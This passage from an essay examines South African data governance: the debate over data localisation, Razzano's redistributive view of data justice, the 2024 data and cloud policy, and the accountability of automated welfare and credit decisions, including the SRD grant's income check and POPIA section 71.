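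But moving data to South Africa doesn't necessarily bring it under South African control. Foreign companies own most of the country's data centres, as the department pointed out, and the United States can order American cloud companies to produce data that they hold abroad. Research ICT Africa argued in its submission that localisation would also directly increase the burden on local innovators, the people the draft was supposed to help. A multinational can spread the cost of a local copy over millions of customers, while a start-up with a few hundred may be unable to afford the foreign software its competitors use.

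A government can also localise only some kinds of data. Nyamwena and Mondliwa, writing for a South African competition research centre in 2020, describe a "positive list approach", under which data flows freely except in selected sectors, most often health and banking. This gives the state control where losing access would be most dangerous, though officials still have to justify each sector they list.

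The Mandela Institute, at the University of the Witwatersrand's law school, later used Razzano's findings in its work on localisation. In research for the institute, van der Berg concludes that South Africa should lead efforts to make data systems and policies compatible across Africa and the world, and should balance data protection against economic development. Van der Berg's emphasis is close to Razzano's, but is more on how localisation affects sustainable development than on what it means to own data.

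### Data justice as redistribution

Razzano argues that rights alone cannot achieve data justice and that data governance should also redistribute the benefits of data, so she is not arguing for the state to leave data to the market. For example, a supermarket chain might respect every customer's privacy and let each of them see their own purchases, but still be the only one able to learn from ten million purchases at once. This would violate no one's rights, but most of the benefit would go to the chain, and the small shop next door would learn nothing.

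Research ICT Africa similarly argues, in a later submission to the United Nations on the Global Digital Compact, an international agreement on digital policy, that without economic justice, rules that apply equally to everyone can still produce unfair results. Anyone may use open data in theory, but powerful companies can usually do the most with it. Research ICT Africa therefore calls for economic regulation that spreads the opportunities of the data economy, as well as rules that prevent harm. Razzano is not listed among the people who prepared the submission.

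Razzano is enthusiastic about open data, and in a 2021 submission she and her colleagues asked the government to make its open data strategy the first priority. On its own, however, such a strategy could widen the gap between a multinational with a hundred data scientists and a local firm with none. Razzano and her colleagues also asked for more funding for data-intensive research at universities and a stronger focus on skills, which would help more people use what the government publishes. They suggested that the proposed advisory council could give people outside government a part in decisions about data.

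Rules on data have to address unequal access and influence, because cash transfers can't. A transfer can't give a small company the information it needs to compete, or give grant recipients a say in how a contractor uses their records. An economist might argue that redistribution still belongs in the tax system, where the government can take money from companies that profit from data and spend it on poor households without interfering in how anyone uses data. Razzano's own preference for taxation partly supports that argument, but it applies only to redistributing money.

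### The African Union's framework

In February 2022 the African Union's Executive Council endorsed the *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022), which gives member states recommendations for their own data policies. Razzano was one of many people who contributed to it, and she helped with the drafting. The acknowledgements do not name her, but they credit Research ICT Africa and the German development agency GIZ with technical and financial support. The people they name include Fredriksson and the African Union official Souhila Amazouz, who had both been on the May 2021 panel with Razzano, so several contributors already shared her doubts about restricting data flows.

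Much of the framework fits her argument. It recommends that member states let data flow across the continent while protecting human rights and sharing the benefits fairly. It supports portability, so that people are not locked into one provider and gig workers can move between platforms. It also recommends open data standards, tax policy that raises revenue without distorting local markets, and clarification from governments that intellectual property law does not generally impede the flow of data. South Africa had proposed a regulator reporting to a minister, but the framework recommends independent data protection authorities and coordination between autonomous regulators.

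But the framework still uses the language of sovereignty and ownership. Its foreword lists preserving "states' sovereignty and ownership" among its aims, and one recommendation is that governments consider "national ownership" when choosing partners, to avoid foreign interference. In development policy, national ownership often means that a country directs its own programmes, which would be compatible with Razzano's view. But a government that wanted to claim its citizens' data as property could still quote the foreword in support. The framework also supports regional and continental infrastructure for hosting data, so the African Union clearly thinks location matters to some extent, even if it prefers data to move between African countries.

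### What the final policy kept

The government published the final policy on 31 May 2024 without the draft's claim that data generated in South Africa belongs to South Africa. It also dropped the general localisation rules, including the duty to keep local copies, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Key Data & Cybersecurity Laws*. Under the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *National Policy on Data and Cloud* (2024), only government data whose content relates to national security and sovereignty must stay in the country. This is in effect a positive list with one entry, though the entry is broad because officials could interpret "sovereignty" widely.

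The government also scaled back other plans. Ndlovu (2024), in *State scraps plan for own cloud data centres*, reports that it had moved away from putting all its data in a single state-owned centre. The State Information Technology Agency will instead get infrastructure and cloud services from private companies. The policy also no longer includes a single data regulator and leaves much of the work to regulators in each sector.

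These changes closely match Razzano's objections, but there is no evidence that she caused them. Thousands of others had commented, and companies such as Microsoft had commercial reasons to oppose the draft. The final policy's references include the article by Nyamwena and Mondliwa and a 2022 Mandela Institute brief by Kugler on localisation and trade, but nothing by Razzano or Research ICT Africa. Her arguments may have reached the department through the consultation or other people's work.

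The final policy reflects her objections more than her alternatives. The draft had promised a regulatory framework for portability and interoperability, but the final policy asks only that cloud providers be open about the costs and technical implications when a customer signs a contract. That may help a company choose between two cloud services, but it doesn't help a driver who wants to take five years of ratings to another app. None of the policy's specific measures deals with taxing digital companies.

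The final policy goes further on redistribution. It calls for free internet access for poor communities and a "Data for Development Framework" that would make private companies' data available to government, small businesses, start-ups and citizens, within the limits of data protection law. This would widen access without changing who owns the data, which is much closer to Razzano's approach than the 2021 property claim was. But the policy does not specify which data companies would have to share, who would pay to prepare it, or what would happen to companies that refused.

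## Algorithms in public administration

The 2024 policy deals mainly with who may store, share and use data. When a government department uses software to decide from that data who gets a grant or a home loan, people also need a way to contest the decision. In *The public-private*, a policy brief for Research ICT Africa, Razzano (2020) describes AI as "data processing plus". Data governance covers the processing, but Razzano thinks the "plus", which is the decision the software produces, needs its own layers of accountability.

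Suppose SASSA lawfully obtains a woman's accurate bank records and keeps them secure, but its software counts a loan from her sister as income and rejects her application. She needs someone to reconsider the decision, which stricter data security would not provide.

### When a company does the state's work

Razzano's example is the grants contractor Cash Paymaster Services (CPS). When asked about the company's responsibilities to grant recipients, its former chief executive, Serge Belamant, said, "We're not a government, we are a company. We work for profit."

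The Constitutional Court disagreed in *AllPay*, the case brought by the losing bidder, in which it had already declared the award of the grants contract invalid. Its ruling on the remedy, which Razzano's brief quotes, came in April 2014, though the brief also mentions a hearing in 2016. Justice Froneman reasoned that CPS had to keep paying grants because it had taken on constitutional duties when it agreed to perform a public function. The state still had its own duty to provide social assistance, and CPS had to avoid interfering with people's enjoyment of it.

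Razzano calls the legal basis for these duties "murky". Drawing on the legal scholar Finn, *The public-private* points out that the judgment sometimes treats CPS as an organ of state because of the work it did. Elsewhere in the judgment, the duties seem to come from the contract, or from the Bill of Rights applying directly to private parties.

An AI supplier's duties could depend heavily on whether they come from a contract, a public function or the Bill of Rights itself. Suppose SASSA hires a company to check applicants' incomes, and that company licenses its scoring software from a developer abroad. If the duties come from the contract, the developer has none, because it never signed a contract with SASSA. If they come from performing a public function, the developer can argue that it only sells software. The Bill of Rights might bind the developer directly, but perhaps only require it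 not to harm anyone's rights.

Razzano does not choose between the three. She cares most that the Court was willing to extend constitutional duties to companies at all, and she wants the law to concentrate on giving citizens a remedy. She also notes a trend in international human rights law towards duties for companies that have no contract with the state. These duties may include assessing a system's risks in advance.

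*AllPay* is a less certain precedent for software suppliers than for payment contractors. CPS ran the grants system itself, and SASSA could not pay people without it. A firm whose program runs on a department's own computers, under officials' control, has less power to harm recipients and can more plausibly argue that the public function belongs to the department. The ruling is more useful against the department. Since a contractor's duties add to the state's, SASSA cannot defend the wrongful rejection of an applicant by blaming its supplier.

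### Four systems in three countries

African governments already use automated decision-making, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about people, with or without machine learning. Daily Maverick's *Transparency and accountability are fundamental for the use of algorithms*, an opinion piece from about March 2022, discusses four examples. The South African Revenue Service uses a "risk engine" to help find taxpayers who may not be complying. Drakenstein, a municipality in the Western Cape, uses an algorithm to manage its register of poor households. The other two systems serve Nigeria's National Cash Transfer Programme and Kenya's affordable housing programme.

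The writer refers to research with colleagues on the Nigerian, Kenyan and Drakenstein systems. This appears to be *Algorithms and Administrative Justice*, a study by Fola Adeleke, Beyleveld and Razzano that Beyleveld describes on the law blog AfricLaw. Any of the three could have written the opinion piece, so it is safer to attribute its views to their joint research than to Razzano alone.

The piece expects automation to bring savings and better-run services, and it accepts that taking a decision away from an official can be an advantage in itself. The revenue service said its risk engine was "agnostic to who the taxpayer is", and someone who worked on the Drakenstein system welcomed moving the decision a little further from politics. A councillor may find it harder to put a friend on the register if software applies the same test to everyone.

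But the same test can give the wrong answer to everyone with the same mistake in their records. If a municipality's property records still list a house that a family lost two years ago, software with no data on the family's politics will still leave them off the register. Razzano therefore rejects the idea that algorithms are neutral. Designers can build biases into them, and she worries even more about bias and inaccuracy in the underlying data in South Africa.

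Kenya's government aimed to deliver at least 500,000 affordable homes by 2022. People apply through a portal called BomaYangu, Swahili for "my home". According to AfricLaw, a supposedly fully automated credit and risk system then gathers data about the applicant's device, social networks and email, along with a psychometric profile and records from phone companies, utilities and credit bureaus. The system turns these into a credit profile, and applicants whose profile fails the credit check cannot get housing finance through the programme.

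A housing applicant might be rejected because a credit bureau has recorded her brother's unpaid loan under her name. Kenya's Data Protection Act gives her some protection by restricting decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have significant effects. Consent is one of the exceptions, but an applicant who needs a home may have little choice but to give it. Even then, the organisation must tell her in writing that software alone made the decision, and she can ask for a new decision that involves a person. Adeleke, Beyleveld and Razzano argue that Kenyan administrative law also applies to the system, even if a private company runs it.

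Beyleveld asks whether enforcing all these rights might use up the money governments hope to save by automating. If 50,000 rejected applicants asked for a human decision, Kenya would need many of the staff it had hoped to do without. Governments can afford these reviews only if few people have grounds to ask for one, which is a reason to test a system's accuracy before using it.

None of this establishes how many Kenyans the system wrongly rejected. The evidence on the other systems is also thin. A TechCabal commentary says that Nigeria's social register has excluded millions of people who should qualify, but gives no source. *Algorithms and Administrative Justice in Africa* (Adeleke and Razzano, 2024) examines gaps in the oversight of Nigeria's systems, and deliberately includes decision software that does not count as AI. Another Daily Maverick article found no conclusive evidence of algorithmic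 error at the revenue service, but said that secrecy was still damaging public trust. The service has since continued to automate, and Mail & Guardian's *AI is deciding your future, but South Africans are watching blindly* (2026) reports that it uses AI to enforce compliance, detect risk and deal with taxpayers.

### Transparency by design

The opinion piece proposes "transparency by design", under which public bodies would plan from the start for outsiders to check their systems. People would get information about how a system works, what results it produces, how the state bought it, and how good its data is. The piece argues that this is necessary because people who distrust a revenue service can't switch to another, as they could with a shop, and because a mistake can deprive people of services they need. It recommends putting transparency and accountability first, then better public data,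 and only then rules specific to AI.

Suppliers may object that this would expose their trade secrets. OpenGlobalRights' *Why does algorithmic transparency matter and what can we do about it?* accepts that a government cannot publish algorithms that intellectual property law protects. It also reports that civil society groups in Colombia and Spain had to go to court after officials refused them information about public algorithms.

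However, much of the information people need is not secret. Chile's guidelines recommend that public bodies publish each system's name, purpose, version and owner, along with how it works, what types of data it uses and where to complain. They also recommend updating this information at least monthly. Without seeing any code, a rejected applicant could learn from such a list that the system uses credit bureau records, and then check her own.

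The revenue service has a better reason for secrecy, because a taxpayer who knew that claims above R50,000 triggered an audit could claim R49,000. This justifies hiding the trigger, but the service could still publish how often audits of flagged taxpayers find nothing wrong. An independent auditor could examine the rest in confidence.

South Africa's access-to-information law, PAIA, applies to records in any form, so a requester can already ask for a contract, a technical specification or the results of accuracy tests. The code is much harder to get. Section 42 lets a public body refuse to release a state-owned computer program, and the protection for commercial secrets covers many suppliers' programs. The public-interest override could still apply if the code would reveal a serious breach of the law, but a requester might need the code to show the breach.

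PAIA also gives access only to records that exist. If a department has never measured how often its software is wrong, it has no error rate to disclose. This is a strong argument for building in transparency at the start, for example through a contract that requires the supplier to test the system and keep the results.

### The relief grant's income check

The best evidence of wrongful exclusion comes from the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the opinion piece does not discuss. SASSA launched the grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant, and it now pays R370 a month. Stuff reports that regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated an automated decision as definitive. The software checks applicants' bank accounts for income above R624 a month.

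According to Context's *How is South Africa's welfare algorithm failing the poor?*, the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ) found that South Africa's automated welfare check counted maintenance, loans, one-off gifts and money held for other people as "means". For example, the software would reject an unemployed mother who received R400 in child maintenance and borrowed R300 from her brother, because the R700 coming into her account is R76 over the limit.

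The IEJ surveyed 900 people and found that only 10.3% of those eligible received the grant. That cannot be the national rate, because about 8 million people receive the grant and the IEJ estimates that 17 to 18 million are eligible. Up to 47% of eligible people could therefore be receiving it. Some of those who don't receive it never applied, perhaps because they had no phone, so no algorithm rejected them. The IEJ's figures on rejections are better evidence about the software. The bank check accounted for 80% of rejections, while the IEJ thought it should account for only 24%.

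The IEJ and the campaign group #PayTheGrants are also the two applicants in a court challenge to the grant's rules. In court they gave a lower error rate, saying the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Even if the true rate is half that, the check turns away a very large number of people who have almost nothing.

SASSA's data show that 98% of 10 million appeals failed in the 2024 financial year. In principle the software could be nearly always right, but an appeal decided only on the same bank data will tend to repeat the same mistake, and the IEJ was still asking for applicants to be allowed to submit supporting documents.

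The government has good reason to check incomes, since paying the grant to a million people who don't qualify would cost R4.4 billion a year. The finance ministry told Context that checks across databases prevent incorrect payments, that no rejection is permanent and that officials call people in to explain their income. But the system rejected Brenda Mtshali, a street vendor in Soweto, more than half a dozen times, and when she went to a SASSA office, staff told her to appeal online.

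The High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional on 23 January 2025. Gaertner, in *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*, writes that the court held that automation had unfairly excluded eligible people. The court ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income threshold and progressively increase the grant.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Global Center on AI Governance, which Adeleke co-founded and leads, joined as a friend of the court to give evidence-based argument on the effects of automated decisions. The National Treasury warned that complying with the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year. That figure is for expanding the grant, so it is little guide to the cost of making the income check more accurate. The judges asked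 whether people too poor to buy a cellphone should have to apply online. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not given judgment on 25 November.

### Would section 71 have helped?

Section 71 of POPIA, South Africa's data protection law, restricts decisions that have legal or other significant effects on a person and are based "solely" on automated processing intended to build a profile of them. The law firm Werksmans explains that a profile can cover a person's creditworthiness, health or conduct, for example. A rejected grant applicant could have trouble proving nearly every one of these conditions.

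The government might argue that comparing a bank balance with R624 does not create a profile. It might also rely on an exception for decisions made under a law that sets out appropriate measures to protect people's interests, and cite the online appeal as such a measure. An appeal that fails 98% of the time is a poor safeguard, but the section does not specify how effective the measures must be.

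Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, warns that the word "solely" could also let an organisation avoid the section by having an official approve whatever the software recommends. If an official gets 600 recommendations a day and approves each with a click, the software is in effect making the decisions. European guidelines address this by requiring a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the outcome. Novazi cites research suggesting that even reviewers who do examine the recommendations often miss errors because they lack the time, expertise or incentive to challenge the software.

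POPIA also contains no explicit right to an explanation. Legal scholars have tried to infer one, partly from the duty to tell people enough about a system's logic to respond to it. Novazi proposes adding the right to the law, along with independent audits. This would most help applicants like those in the Kenyan case, since nobody could guess how a credit system weighs email data against utility bills.

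Publishing more about the software would have helped researchers and lawyers prove that the problem was widespread, but it would have done less for Mtshali. The R624 threshold was public, and the system notified her that it had identified an income source, so she could work out that it had probably counted money her family lent her. Her difficulty was that nobody with the power to change the decision would look at her explanation. She would still have needed an official to hear her case, which is the kind of remedy Razzano called for in 2020.

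*If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* makes a broader criticism, arguing that transparency does not address the reasons governments adopt these systems, such as pressure to cut costs and partnerships with profit-seeking companies. The opinion piece partly anticipates this by asking for information about procurement, but knowing that SASSA chose the cheapest check would not by itself make SASSA pay for a better one.

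### The withdrawn AI policy

Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment in March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April. The news site News24 then found that several of the academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said that an internal inquiry had confirmed that the draft cited fictitious sources, and announced that he was withdrawing it. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he calls the failure "not a mere technical issue".

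ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) describes the references as AI hallucinations, false information that a language model presents as fact. Nobody caught them when the draft went through a department and a Cabinet meeting. Approval by people, even senior ones, is a weak safeguard if they don't check what they are approving. Novazi has the same worry about section 71.

Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that the department could rework the policy, and a notice of 12 June made it official. Schutters reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026) that Malatsi promised in September to put a new draft before Cabinet by the end of the financial year, in March 2027. Whitehead reports in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026) that the public will not see the new draft until Cabinet approves it for comment. In November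 the officials rewriting the policy told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief MPs on it, according to Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026). MPs are now considering a separate AI Act.
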